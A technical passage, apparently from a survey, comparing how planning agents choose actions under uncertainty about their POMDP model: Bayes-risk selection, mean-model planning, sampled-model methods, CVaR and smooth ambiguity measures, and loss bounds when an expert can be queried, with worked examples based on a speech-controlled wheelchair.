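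E[T · V] = E[T] · E[V] + Cov(T, V)

and the covariance, which is 4 here, drops out when V is held fixed. It would really be zero if the world drew a new model before every step, so that a good first step said nothing about the second. For a wheelchair, this would mean a recogniser whose accuracy changed at random with each word. A recogniser that copes badly with a particular voice will go on coping badly with it.

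The second step is safer at first, but experience can make T and Ω dependent even if the designer's initial belief treats them as independent. When the chair's recogniser outputs "printer" and then "kitchen", either the user has changed destination or the recogniser has made a mistake, so evidence against one explanation is evidence for the other.

None of this makes mean-model planning useless, and in simulation the dialogue manager that used it did improve with experience. But it is the method at fault in Doshi and Roy's example of the chair that always confirms and never discovers that open questions are better:

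R(ask) > R(confirm) = E[R(confirm)] > E[R(ask)]

They stress that this happens even when the designer has said the estimate for the open question is very uncertain. That statement widens the agent's belief over models but does not change the average, and the agent uses only the average.

The Bayes-risk rule keeps the whole set of models, but it does not solve this problem on its own. Suppose the confirming question and the open question are equally informative, but confirming carries a penalty of 2 and asking openly carries a penalty of either 1 or 9, with equal probability. The expected loss is 0.5 for confirming and 3.5 for asking openly, so the rule also confirms every time. The two methods must agree here because the value is linear in the unknown reward. The expected loss of 0.5 does reflect the uncertainty, but it affects the choice only if querying the expert carries a penalty below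 0.5. A full Bayesian planner would try the open question once if it expected to ask more than six further questions, because an even chance of reducing the penalty by 1 on each of them would outweigh the extra expected penalty of 3.

### Voting, and following one sampled model

The agent can also use a set of solved models without averaging anything. It can add up the probabilities of the models under which each action is best and choose the action with the highest total, or it can pick one model and take the best action under it. Both methods use only which action is best under a model and ignore how much worse the others are.

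In the example with bold, moderate and safe actions, suppose the probabilities are now 0.6 for model 1 and 0.4 for model 2. The average values are:

- bold: 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 40 = −4
- moderate: 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.2
- safe: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 4 = 4

The rule picks the moderate action, which neither model recommends. Voting picks the bold action, the worst of the three, because the model that favours it has a majority. An agent that drew one model at random and followed it would be bold 60 percent of the time and safe 40 percent, for an average of −0.8. The rule gives no extra weight to the bad model here, as CVaR or a worst-case criterion would. It avoids the bold action because a loss of 44 with probability 0.4 is too large to ignore, even in a plain average. (The table does not determine what a mean-model agent would do, since models with different parameters can give the same action values.)

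The main reason to follow one sampled model is that it helps the agent learn. In *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning*, Strens (2000) proposed that the agent draw a model from its belief at the start of each trial, solve it, and follow the resulting policy until the trial ends. The agent then occasionally tries any action that might be best. As its belief narrows, the sampled models become more alike and its policy changes less from trial to trial. Strens reports that the method always converges to the optimal policy when the process does not change and its states are discrete. When each trial consists of a single decision, the method is equivalent to Thompson sampling, which is used to choose among options with unknown payoffs.

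Strens argues for keeping the same model for several steps, because testing a hypothesis usually takes a coherent series of actions. Suppose an unexplored room is five steps away, and half the weight is on models in which the trip is worth making. An agent that draws one model per trial will go there half the time. If it drew a new model at every step, it would take all five steps in only about 3 percent of its attempts. This criticism applies to Medusa, which draws a new model for every action.

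According to Strens, the action with the highest expected return over all the models is the best choice for an agent whose only aim is to use its present knowledge for one step, but it is too hard to compute for any but the simplest models. Without queries, the Bayes-risk rule estimates that action from a small sample. The rule lacks the exploration that makes Strens's method converge. For a wheelchair this may be an advantage, because under Strens's method an agent that drew a model with a mild penalty for wrong trips would spend the whole trial acting as if the penalty were mild, and the user would suffer for it.

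Dearden and colleagues add a bonus for exploration to the averaged action values. In the simplest version of their method, the agent draws k models, solves each, and takes the weighted average of each action's values, as in the Bayes-risk rule. It then adds a bonus called the value of perfect information to each action's average. For an action that is not currently the best, the bonus is the average amount by which its true value might exceed the average value of the current best action. For the current best action, it is the average amount by which its true value might fall short of the average value of the second-best action. The bonus is zero if learning the action's true value could not change the agent's choice.

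With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, this doesn't change the choice of the moderate action. At 0.7 and 0.3, the average values are 2 for the bold action, 6.9 for the moderate one and 4 for the safe one. The bonus for the bold action is 0.7 × (20 − 6.9) ≈ 9.2, which brings it to about 11.2. The moderate action gets 0.3 × (4 − 2) = 0.6 and reaches 7.5. The agent therefore takes the bold action, with a 30 percent chance of getting −40, while the Bayes-risk rule would have taken the moderate one. Taking the bold action can be sensible if the same choice will come up many times and no single result is a disaster. The 2008 method relies on an expert to avoid such experiments.

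### Assuming that the model will soon be known

On the two crossings, the rule's average was exactly right because the robot had nothing left to decide after it started. Usually the agent has later decisions to make, and each action value in the average assumes that it will make them optimally for that value's model. The agent could do that only if its next action revealed which model was true, which is the simplification mentioned earlier.

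Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare the rule with an older shortcut for POMDPs, the QMDP heuristic, which comes from Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*. QMDP solves the task as though the agent could see the state, then averages the resulting values over the agent's belief over states:

QMDP: take the action with the largest Σₛ b(s) · Q(s, a)

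The Bayes-risk rule has the same form as QMDP, with candidate models in place of states. In a handbook chapter on POMDPs, Spaan explains that QMDP can work very well in some tasks but takes no actions to gather information, since it assumes that any uncertainty about the state will disappear after one step. He illustrates this with a small task from Parr and Russell. The agent arrives in one of two places that look identical, and it needs to know which one it is in to choose the exit with a reward of 1. If it takes a certain action twice, it returns to the same place, having seen a sign that identifies it. These two actions change only the agent's knowledge, so under QMDP's assumption that the agent will gain this knowledge anyway, they only delay the reward.

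The Bayes-risk rule avoids this failure for the hidden state, which its POMDP solutions allow for, but not for the model.

Suppose an agent faces two doors, and opening either one ends the task. Under model 1, the left door gives a reward of 10 and the right door gives −100, and under model 2 the rewards are swapped. The models are equally likely. The agent can also run a test, which gives a reward of −1 and reveals which model is true, or wait, which gives a reward of −0.5 and reveals nothing. The discount factor is 0.95.

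| Action | Value, model 1 | Value, model 2 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the left door | 10 | −100 | 55 |
| Open the right door | −100 | 10 | 55 |
| Test | 8.5 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| Wait | 9 | 9 | 1 |

An agent that knew the model would open the correct door at once and earn 10. If it waited first, it would earn −0.5 + 0.95 × 10 = 9, and if it tested first, −1 + 0.95 × 10 = 8.5. Waiting therefore scores higher than testing under either model, so an agent following the rule waits. It learns nothing by waiting, so it makes the same choice at every step and waits forever. It earns a total of −0.5 / (1 − 0.95) = −10, whereas testing and then opening the correct door would have earned 8.5.

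The value for the test is correct, because the agent knows the model after testing. The value for waiting is too high, since an agent that waited once and then tested would earn only −0.5 + 0.95 × 8.5 ≈ 7.6. The rule's assumption favours actions that delay the decision over actions that prepare for it. The rule would choose the test only if testing carried a smaller immediate penalty than waiting, and the information gained from the test would not affect that choice.

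The option of asking an expert does not necessarily help, because the agent compares the query cost only with the expected loss for the present step, which is 1 here. If a query costs 5, the agent never asks, although an answer would leave it with 10 − 5 = 5 instead of −10. A loss of 1 at every step, with a discount factor of 0.95, adds up to 20, which is the difference between 10 and −10.

The other methods do no better on this problem. In the mean model, both doors are worth −45 and the test gives a random, uninformative answer, so a mean-model agent also waits forever. An agent that follows one sampled model opens a door immediately, for an average of −45, although it would then know the right door if the same task came up again. The bonus of Dearden and colleagues doesn't lead the agent to test either, because it measures the gain from learning the test's value, which is 8.5 under both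 models, so there is nothing to learn. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues warn that this one-step measure may give a very limited view of what the agent can learn from some actions.

The Bayes-risk rule sometimes does much worse than planning with the mean model. If the test is removed and the bad door is worth −5 instead of −100, opening either door earns 2.5 on average. A mean-model agent opens one immediately, and no policy can earn more because the agent has no way to learn which door is better. Under the Bayes-risk rule, the expected loss is 7.5 for opening a door and still 1 for waiting, so the agent waits forever and ends up with −10.

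In this example, and in any other where only the rewards are unknown and the agent gets no information about them, the value of every policy is linear in the unknown rewards, so the best policy for the mean model is also the best full Bayesian plan. The passive agent described earlier also has unknown rewards and gets no information about them, although its transition and observation tables are uncertain too. Averaging values instead of parameters therefore improves on planning with the mean model where the uncertain probabilities of successive steps multiply, as on the crossings, but it can do worse where the rule's average includes the benefit of knowledge that the agent will never get.

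How much this matters depends on whether the harmless actions in a task are informative. In a dialogue, the cautious action is usually to ask the user another question, which also helps the agent learn about the recogniser. The rule works poorly when the safest action is uninformative, such as waiting in front of the doors.

### Planning over a set of sampled models

The designer could avoid the difficulty with the two doors by describing the same problem with a single known model, treating the position of the good door as a hidden state rather than as uncertainty about the model. Any competent POMDP solver would then find that the agent should test first, for a value of 8.5.

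Makino and Takeuchi turn this observation into a method. Their agent learns by watching an expert perform a task, draws sampled models that fit both the expert's actions and the environment's responses, and then plans with all of them at once. They number the samples from 1 to M and add the number m to the hidden state. At the start every m has probability 1/M, and m never changes:

T̃([s, m], a, [s′, m′]) = Tₘ(s, a, s′) if m′ = m, and 0 otherwise

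The observations and rewards for the pair [s, m] are those of model m. The result is a larger but ordinary POMDP, which was given to a standard solver. Because m is part of the state, the solver takes into account that an action may reveal which m is true, and the optimal policy includes tests whenever they increase the expected total reward. It also gets both crossings right, since the same m governs both steps.

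In a version of the tiger problem with four unknown parameters, they used 90 samples, which makes 180 combined states because the tiger has two possible positions. The wheelchair model has 10 states, so 15 samples would make 150 combined states and 50 would make 500. Doshi-Velez and colleagues mention solvers that can handle POMDPs with tens of thousands of states, which suggests that planning over a modest set of samples may be feasible even where planning over all possible models is not. But the number of states is only a rough guide to difficulty, because the combined policy has to cover every mixture of beliefs about the models and about the state within each model. The agent also has to solve the combined problem again whenever it draws new models, while the Bayes-risk rule needs only a separate solution for each new model.

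Planning over samples removes the assumption that the model will soon be known, but it adds no new candidate models. The agent assumes that one of the M samples is exactly true and tries to find out which. Makino and Takeuchi note that the policy will be good only if the samples represent the real task well, and that an agent that learns by exploring would need to draw new samples periodically. They kept the same samples because they wanted to measure how much the agent had learned from the demonstration alone. The Bayes-risk rule depends on its samples in the same way.

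Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Planning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, keep a belief over the Dirichlet counts and the hidden state instead of over a fixed list of candidates. As the agent searches ahead, the counts change with each imagined action and observation, so a plan can include learning a probability gradually over many steps. The resulting state space can be infinite, but they prove that a finite version can preserve the values approximately. In practice, they plan by searching forward from the current situation. This search cannot look far ahead, but a short one would be enough to avoid some of the rule's failures. Looking two steps ahead is enough to discover the test in front of the doors, and the task with the two identical places needs three.

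## Mathematical analysis: what risk aversion adds

Every method compared so far weights each model by its probability. An agent averse to model risk would give extra weight to the models under which an action does badly. The Bayes-risk criterion does not rank actions in a risk-averse way, at least not in the economist's sense, although Doshi-Velez and colleagues wrote in 2008 that queries and a "risk-averse action selection criterion" let their agent behave robustly without knowing the true model.

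The action with the smallest expected loss always has the highest average value, so the rule ranks gambles by their average value and is risk-neutral by definition. In the example with the bold, moderate and safe actions, where models 1 and 2 have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the bold action is worth 20 under model 1 and −40 under model 2, for an average of 8. The rule ranks this action equal to a certain 8, but a risk-averse agent would prefer the certain 8.

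The label still has some basis. The rule counts losses under every candidate model, including improbable ones that an agent with a single best guess would ignore. Averaging can also make an agent cautious when the possible losses are lopsided. In one of Doshi's simulations, the penalty for a wrong trip is equally likely to be anything from 20 to 1,000, so it averages 510. With a reward of 100 for the right place, driving off has a positive average reward only when the chair's most likely destination has a probability of at least 84 percent. With a penalty of 20, 17 percent would be enough. A user might well call such a chair risk-averse, but its caution comes from the range of penalties the designer chose, and a range of 20 to 60 would remove most of it.

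Doshi-Velez and colleagues may also have had the queries in mind. In 2012, they wrote that the agent should be "sensitive to the absolute magnitude of the risks it takes", which is why it asks the expert when even the smallest expected loss exceeds the query cost. But this threshold also uses an average. If an action loses 1,000 under a model with probability 0.004 and nothing otherwise, its expected loss is 4, and an agent with a query cost of 5 takes it without asking. The 2012 paper calls the action selection "risk-based", which is the better term.

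### The same three actions under other rules

Rules that really are averse to model risk choose differently from the same table.

| Rule | Bold | Moderate | Safe | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest expected loss | 8.8 | 9.2 | 12.8 | Bold |
| Highest average value | 8 | 7.6 | 4 | Bold |
| Best worst case | −40 | 2 | 4 | Safe |
| Smallest maximum loss | 44 | 11 | 16 | Moderate |
| Best average over the worst half (CVaR, α = 1/2) | −4 | 6.2 | 4 | Moderate |

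The worst-case rule scores an action by its value under the least favourable model. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) explains that, in tasks with many steps, the planner takes a set of plausible models and looks for the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst of them. The rule does not use the models' probabilities, so in the example the agent would take the safe action, and give up 16 under model 1, even if model 2 had only a one-in-a-million chance of being correct.

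The rule's pessimism also depends on the shape of the set. Planners usually let each state-action pair take its worst probabilities independently of the others, because they can then calculate backwards one step at a time. For example, a crossing might have two steps that succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3 under one model, and 0.3 and 0.9 under another. The chance of getting across is 0.27 under both. The usual assumption combines the worst probability for each step, which appears in neither model as a pair, and gives a chance of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If getting across is worth 100, the robot values the attempt at 9 instead of 27 and chooses a safe route worth 20. Rigter describes two remedies. One is to limit how many times the parameters may depart from their expected values. The other is to use a finite set of complete models, as the Bayes-risk rule does, which preserves the connection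 between the steps but rules out the step-by-step backward calculation.

Savage's rule, which minimises the largest possible loss, picks the moderate action. Rigter considers it less conservative than the worst-case rule, because a policy with a small maximum loss has to be nearly optimal under every model, while a worst-case policy only has to do well under the worst model. But the losses depend on which other actions are available. Suppose the agent gains a fourth action worth −10 under model 1 and 20 under model 2. The best value under model 2 rises from 4 to 20, and the maximum losses become 60 for the bold action, 18 for the moderate one, 16 for the safe one and 30 for the new one. The agent now switches from the moderate action to the safe one, although the values of both are unchanged and it doesn't choose the new action. This can't happen under the Bayes-risk rule, because a higher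 best value adds the same amount to every action's expected loss.

Values and losses are therefore interchangeable only for an agent that averages. Any other agent has to decide whether to avoid bad results or large mistakes. If every action is worth about −100 under some model, the worst-case rule compares actions only under that model, where the choice hardly matters. With a rule based on losses, that model would have little effect on the decision, which would depend mainly on the models where a better choice was available.

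### CVaR and coherent measures of risk

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, makes use of the probabilities. It is the average result over the worst fraction α of cases, and here the cases are the candidate models. To compute it, the agent starts with the model under which the action does worst and works upwards until it has collected a total probability of α. For the bold action with α = 1/2, model 2 supplies its whole 0.2 and model 1 supplies the remaining 0.3:

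(0.2 × (−40) + 0.3 × 20) / 0.5 = −4

The moderate action gets (0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 9) / 0.5 = 6.2, and the safe one stays at 4. Only part of model 1's probability enters the calculation. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) treats this part separately because the simpler definition, the average of all results up to the cut-off, fails when one case straddles the cut-off. For the bold action, the simpler definition would include all of model 1 and return the ordinary average of 8.

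The designer sets the degree of aversion through α. At α = 1, CVaR is the expected value, and in this example it is the worst case when α is 0.2 or less. The agent picks the bold action when α is above about 0.96, the moderate action when α is between 0.28 and about 0.96, and the safe action when α is below 0.28. The bold action's lead in average value was only 0.4, so a very slight aversion is enough to make the agent choose another action.

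CVaR can lead to a different choice when it is applied to losses instead of values. At α = 1/4, the CVaR of value is −28 for the bold action, 3.4 for the moderate one and 4 for the safe one, so the agent chooses the safe action. The average losses over the worst quarter are 35.2, 11 and 16 respectively, so an agent minimising this average would choose the moderate action.

Finance also uses a simpler measure, value at risk, which is just the cut-off. For the bold action at α = 1/4 it is 20, because the bad model has a probability of only 0.2. It would still be 20 if the bad model's result were −4,000.

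Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that a measure of financial risk should have, and called the measures that have them coherent. In terms of actions and models, they require the following:

- An action worth at least as much as another under every model scores at least as high.
- Adding a fixed amount to an action's value under every model adds the same amount to its score.
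- Multiplying all its values by a positive number multiplies the score by that number.
- The combined results of two actions score at least as high as the sum of their separate scores, so diversifying never counts as an extra risk.

The expected value, the worst case and CVaR pass every test. Value at risk fails the last one. Subtracting the variance from the average, a common way to penalise spread, fails the first. If the safe action's value rose from 4 to 14 under model 1 and stayed at 4 under model 2, its average would rise to 12, but its variance would rise from 0 to 16. Its score would fall from 4 to −4, so the agent would prefer the original action even though the improved one is at least as good under both models.

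Coherent measures have a second description, which is the one that matters for an agent with an uncertain model. Let xᵢ be the value of an action under model i and wᵢ the probability of that model. Artzner and colleagues proved that a measure is coherent exactly when it has the form

score = min over ζ in B of Σᵢ wᵢ · ζᵢ · xᵢ

This is the version for a finite list of models, which *Robust and Adaptive Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Sharma, Harrison and colleagues, 2019) uses for planning. Each ζᵢ is a multiplier, zero or positive, that raises or lowers the probability of model i, and the new probabilities wᵢ · ζᵢ must still add up to 1. B is a closed, convex set of permitted multipliers. A coherent score is thus the worst average value over a set of reweighted beliefs. The expected value permits no reweighting, the worst case permits any, and CVaR permits all multipliers up to 1/α.

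At α = 1/2, no model's probability can more than double, so model 2's probability can rise from 0.2 to 0.4. The lowest average value is then 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 40 = −4 for the bold action and 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.2 for the moderate one. A risk-neutral agent that assigned model 2 a probability of 0.4 would calculate the same averages.

### Protection against a wrong belief

The theorem gives a precise argument that risk aversion leads to robustness, meaning acceptable performance when the agent's belief over models is wrong. As long as the correct probability of model 2 is at most 0.4, the moderate action is guaranteed to earn at least its score of 6.2 on average, while the bold action might earn as little as −4.

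Whether this protection raises or lowers earnings depends on the direction of the error. If 0.2 was right, the moderate action earns 7.6 instead of 8. If the right probability was 0.4, it earns 10.2 more than the bold action. If the right probability was only 0.1, the moderate action earns 8.3 and the bold one earns 14, so the cautious agent gives up 5.7.

The idea of a right belief makes sense when the model varies from one task to the next. Sharma and colleagues consider a doctor's new patient, whose response to treatment depends on facts about the body that nobody can observe. The right belief is the true frequency of each kind of patient, while the agent's belief may come from limited records or an expert's guess. Sharma and colleagues also argue that any belief is wrong in a sense, because only one model is true for the patient at hand.

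That second argument is weaker than it appears. To cover the possibility that model 2 is certainly true, the permitted beliefs must include ones that raise its probability from 0.2 to 1. This requires an α of 0.2 or less, which gives the worst-case rule again. With 50 equally weighted models, α would have to be 0.02. A milder aversion protects against moderately wrong probabilities but doesn't guarantee performance under each single model. The moderate action is worth 2 under model 2, against −40 for the bold one, but this comes from the values in the table, not from the theorem.

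Aversion to model risk makes an agent robust to errors in the weights it gives its models, but not to the absence of the true model from its list. The adjustments multiply the agent's own probabilities, so a model with probability zero stays at zero. If a wheelchair user wants a destination that is missing from every candidate model, the chair won't allow for it, however risk-averse it is. A very small probability is nearly as bad, since at α = 1/2 a probability of 0.001 can rise only to 0.002.

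Sharma and colleagues apply the measure to whole policies by treating the problem as a game between the agent and an imaginary adversary. In each round, the adversary finds the permitted belief under which the agent's current policy does worst, and the agent plans a response to the beliefs the adversary has chosen so far. Each side then mixes its new move into the average of its earlier ones. For one version of the algorithm, they prove that this process converges to an optimal policy for the chosen risk measure. The adversary's step is a linear program that requires a finite list of models, so this method also depends on sampled models.

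The risk measure applies to whole policies, and applying it to the action values in the Bayes-risk rule instead can lead to different choices. In the two-door example, the values of waiting and testing are each the same under every model, so an agent that applied CVaR or the worst case to these values would still wait forever. An agent that compared whole policies would test first. Risk aversion cannot correct the rule's overestimate of waiting, because that overestimate is the same under every model.

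The analysis so far covers uncertainty about which model is true, but not chance within a model. Suppose an action yields 100 or −60 on the toss of a fair coin, whichever model is true. Its value is 20 under every model, so CVaR over models is also 20, even though the worst half of the results average −60. Sharma and colleagues accept this because they assume that each model describes chance well. Rigter considers it natural to average within each model when a policy will run many times, since good and bad luck then cancel out, but points out that this ignores the risk of a poor result on any one run. In one chapter, Rigter instead applies CVaR to the total reward, which covers both kinds of uncertainty. Unlike luck within a model, errors in the model don't tend to cancel out over many runs. If the chair's model is wrong, a hundred trips can all go wrong in the same way unless the chair learns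 from them.

### A smooth version

CVaR has a sharp boundary between the cases that count and those that do not. Economists studying how people choose when they are unsure of the odds arrived at a gentler alternative, and Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, stress how closely the two fields are connected. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, use "ambiguity" for uncertainty about which probabilities are right. In the notation used here, their model gives an action the score

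Σᵢ wᵢ · φ(xᵢ)

where φ is an increasing function. In the original, xᵢ is the expected utility of the action under the probabilities of model i. If φ is a straight line, the agent ranks actions by their average value, so the Bayes-risk rule is the linear case. If φ is concave, which means that it flattens out as x grows, a fall in value under one model hurts more than an equal rise under an equally likely model helps, and the agent is averse to ambiguity.

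One convenient choice is φ(x) = −(1/k) · e^(−kx), where a larger k means a stronger aversion. To compare the results with ordinary values, the agent can convert each score into the certain amount that it would find equally good:

−(1/k) · ln Σᵢ wᵢ · e^(−k·xᵢ)

With k = 0.01, this comes to about 4.8 for the bold action, 7.6 for the moderate one and 4 for the safe one. The bold action scores highest only if k is below about 0.0014, and the safe one only if k is above about 0.8.

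*Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2019) uses this exponential form for agents that learn. For small k, it is roughly the average minus k/2 times the variance. The variance across the two models is 576 for the bold action and about 8 for the moderate one, so even a small k reverses their order. When the agent adjusts its policy, the paper's formula weights each model by its probability times e^(−kx), which again amounts to a reweighted belief. For the bold action, model 2's effective weight rises from 0.2 to 0.31 at k = 0.01 and to 0.83 at k = 0.05. CVaR puts a fixed limit on the reweighting, whereas here the weight keeps growing as the result gets worse, although a model with probability zero still has no weight.

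Sharma and colleagues prefer coherent measures to exponential ones, which they say lead to absurd decisions in some simple examples. One difficulty is that an exponential agent's choices depend on the scale of the rewards. If the designer multiplies every reward by 100, an agent that uses CVaR makes the same choices as before, but an exponential agent with k = 0.01 now behaves as if k were 1 and takes the safe action. The designer therefore has to choose k with the units of reward in mind.

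The smooth model separates what the agent believes from how cautious it is. Klibanoff and colleagues contrast it with an older model in which the decision maker takes the worst case over a set of probabilities. In that model, one agent may have a larger set than another because it knows less or because it is more cautious, and there is no way to distinguish the two. In the smooth model, the weights wᵢ represent the agent's beliefs and φ represents its caution, so a designer can estimate the weights from data and set φ according to how much harm a mistake would do. The older model is the extreme case of infinite aversion.

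An agent might treat these two kinds of probability differently because it trusts one less than the other. Klibanoff and colleagues imagine someone who guesses that a particular expert has a 20 percent chance of being the best informed, but trusts this figure less than a 20 percent chance in a lottery. They start from an example by Daniel Ellsberg in which exactly one of three events, A, B and C, will happen. A has probability 1/3, and nobody knows how the remaining 2/3 is split between B and C. The person prefers a prize of 10 on A to the same prize on B, but prefers the prize on "B or C", whose probability is known to be 2/3, to the prize on "A or C". A concave φ permits both choices, but no single belief supports both, because the first implies that A is more likely than B and the second implies the reverse.

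Klibanoff and colleagues concede that it is debatable whether a rational agent should choose this way, though they think many people would stand by their choices after reflection. A defender of the Bayes-risk rule can answer that the probability of 0.2 already expresses all the agent's doubt about model 2, and that anyone who thinks it should be 0.4 should use that number instead. This answer is good if someone chose the 0.2 carefully, but weaker if the number is a designer's rough guess, as the initial belief over models usually is.

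The original smooth model also needs preferences over bets on which probabilities are right, and it is not obvious how to settle such bets. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derive the same formula from preferences over ordinary acts. They give special attention to a decision maker who believes that data could reveal the true probabilities. This case fits the wheelchair, since a long enough record would show how accurate its speech recogniser is, but not the passive agent, which never learns the rewards.

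### Objections and replies

An agent averse to model risk can never have a higher average reward, under its own belief, than an agent that maximises the average. How much lower its average is depends on the task. In the example, the moderate action lowers the average by 0.4 and the safe one by 4. Part of this loss can be unnecessary, because several policies may share the best possible CVaR but differ in expected reward. For tasks with a known model, Rigter addresses this by choosing the policy with the highest expected reward among them.

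Excessive caution is a more serious complaint, and it applies most clearly to the worst-case rule. Rigter objects that the rule may sacrifice performance in the vast majority of cases to improve it in one very unlikely case. Sharma and colleagues make a similar criticism, and add that a planner that ignores its belief over models cannot optimally balance exploring with using what it knows. The designer can make CVaR and the smooth model as mild as they like, but has to choose the setting. Under the reweighting theorem, a designer who thinks that the probabilities could be too low by a factor of two, but not by much more, has a reason to set α to 1/2.

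Aversion to model risk also discourages exploration, because the actions an agent knows least about tend to be the ones whose values vary most between models. Suppose a user scores every question the wheelchair asks. A confirming question has a penalty of 2, and an open question has a fixed but unknown penalty that is equally likely to be 1 or 2.5. A risk-neutral agent asks the open question, since its average penalty is 1.75, and learns the true penalty from the first score. An agent that uses CVaR with α = 1/2 evaluates the open question at 2.5, so it always confirms and never learns the true penalty. If that penalty is 1, the agent loses 1 on every question. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis also conclude from their experiments that risk-averse policies explore less.

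Planning ahead can restore some of the exploration. If the chair expects to ask ten questions, trying the open one first and then keeping the better of the two gives a total penalty of 10 under the favourable model and 20.5 under the other, compared with 20 for always confirming. An agent that applies CVaR to these totals will try the open question if α is above 0.525, while an agent that looks only one question ahead needs an α above 0.75. If α is 1/2 or below, no number of future questions makes the trial worthwhile, because the favourable model no longer affects the CVaR. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis suggest that an agent could vary its risk aversion over time when it knows that the uncertainty will resolve later. Asking an expert can also help, since the agent can learn from the answer without trying the doubtful action.

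The agent's preferences can also change as it learns, even though its goals stay the same. Suppose there are four equally likely models and α = 1/2. Under models 1 and 2, the agent will receive 20 whatever it does. Under models 3 and 4, it must choose between a certain 4 and a gamble worth 10 under model 3 and nothing under model 4. Before choosing, it will learn which pair contains the true model. In advance, the worst half of the cases is models 3 and 4, where the gamble averages 5, so the agent plans to gamble. If it then learns that the true model is 3 or 4, the worst half becomes model 4 alone, where the gamble yields 0, so the agent takes the certain 4. An agent that maximises the average would prefer the gamble both before and after learning this.

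One response is to have the agent commit to a policy for a whole episode, as Eriksson and Dimitrakakis do with their policy-gradient agent. Another is to apply the risk measure again at every step, so that the agent's plans already account for its later caution. This makes its preferences consistent over time, but the caution compounds. In Rigter's example, two steps lead to four equally likely outcomes, and the two worst have costs of 4 and 2. With α = 1/2, the CVaR of the total cost is the average of these two, which is 3. The step-by-step version takes the worse half at the first step and again at the second, which leaves only the worst quarter of the outcomes and gives a value of 4. The Bayes-risk rule has some of this trouble too, as the agent that keeps waiting in front of the two doors shows.

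Finally, the result depends on how the agent drew its models. Suppose a dangerous kind of model holds 1 percent of the belief over models. A set of 15 samples will miss it 86 percent of the time, a set of 50 about 60 percent of the time, and a set of 500 less than 1 percent of the time. An agent that follows the worst-case rule will therefore usually ignore the danger with 15 samples and almost always guard against it with 500, even though its belief is the same. CVaR becomes more stable as the number of samples grows, because each model's weight approaches its true probability, but it is erratic with few samples. At α = 0.1, an agent with 50 equally weighted samples bases each action's score on five of them, and an agent with 15 bases it on one and a half. A designer who knows which kind of model is dangerous can include such models deliberately and correct their weights by importance sampling.

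## Proofs: what is guaranteed when the agent can ask an expert

Being able to ask an expert protects an agent even without risk aversion. The agent acts on its own only when its smallest expected loss is no greater than the query cost ξ. Otherwise it asks the expert, which adds ξ to its loss and gives it the right answer. Doshi-Velez and colleagues use this rule to derive limits on the agent's total loss over a task and on the number of questions it will ask. The main limit on losses has a short proof, but it applies to the loss averaged over the agent's belief about models, and it assumes the expert is always right.

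### What an answer is worth

Suppose someone tells the agent which model is true before it acts. In the example with the bold, moderate and safe actions, where models 1 and 2 have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the informed agent would earn 16.8 on average. Without the information, the best average is 8, from the bold action. The difference of 8.8 is the *expected value of perfect information*, and it equals the smallest expected loss. The two are equal for any set of models, because an action's expected loss is the informed agent's average minus the action's average.

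With a query cost of 5, the agent asks and gets 20 − 5 = 15 under model 1 or 4 − 5 = −1 under model 2. The average of 11.8 is higher than 8, so a risk-neutral agent does better by asking. Asking also removes the outcome of −40, even though the agent is not averse to risk.

Let d be the amount by which the first action's value exceeds the second's, which varies from model to model. When there are only two actions, the value of information equals the smallest expected loss, (E|d| − |E[d]|) / 2. Between the bold and safe actions, d is 16 with probability 0.8 and −44 with probability 0.2, which gives (21.6 − 4) / 2 = 8.8 again. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) derives an identity of this kind for uncertainty about a hidden state. The loss is positive exactly when d has some chance of being positive and some chance of being negative. For a given average size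 of d, information is worth most when the two actions have the same average value.

In a task with many steps, the smallest expected loss equals only the value of learning the model now instead of one step later, because the action values assume that the agent will know the model after its next action. In front of the two doors, this is 10 − 9 = 1. For an agent that would otherwise run the test and earn 8.5, knowing the model at once is worth 1.5. In the version without a test, where the bad door is worth −5, knowing the model is worth 7.5, but the smallest expected loss is still 1. The smallest expected loss can't exceed the value of knowing the model, because the rule's estimate of what an uninformed agent can earn is never too low. However, an expert names only one action, and that answer may be worth less than the whole model.

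### From one step to the whole task

To bound the loss over a whole task, start with the true model m. At step t the agent's belief over states under m is bₜ, and it takes action aₜ and receives reward rₜ. Its loss is Vₘ(bₜ) − Qₘ(bₜ, aₜ). The action value consists of the expected immediate reward and the discounted value of the next belief, so on average

lossₜ = Vₘ(bₜ) − rₜ − γ · Vₘ(bₜ₊₁)

Multiply this by γᵗ and add up all the steps. The value of each later belief appears twice, once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, and cancels. What remains is

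Vₘ(b₀) − E[Σₜ γᵗ · rₜ] = E[Σₜ γᵗ · lossₜ]

The left side is the agent's shortfall compared with a planner that knew the true model from the start. It equals the discounted sum of the agent's losses.

The agent doesn't know m, but it can average over its belief. Given everything it has seen by step t, the average of lossₜ over the candidate models is the Bayes risk of the action it takes. If it acts alone, that is at most ξ. If it asks, it pays ξ and has no loss. Each step therefore adds at most ξ · γᵗ to the expected shortfall, query costs included, and

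expected shortfall ≤ ξ + γξ + γ²ξ + … = ξ / (1 − γ)

This bound can be exact, as the agent that waits forever in front of the two doors shows. Its expected loss of 1 at every step adds up to a shortfall of 20. If the query cost were exactly 1, the agent would not ask, and the bound would also be 1 / 0.05 = 20.

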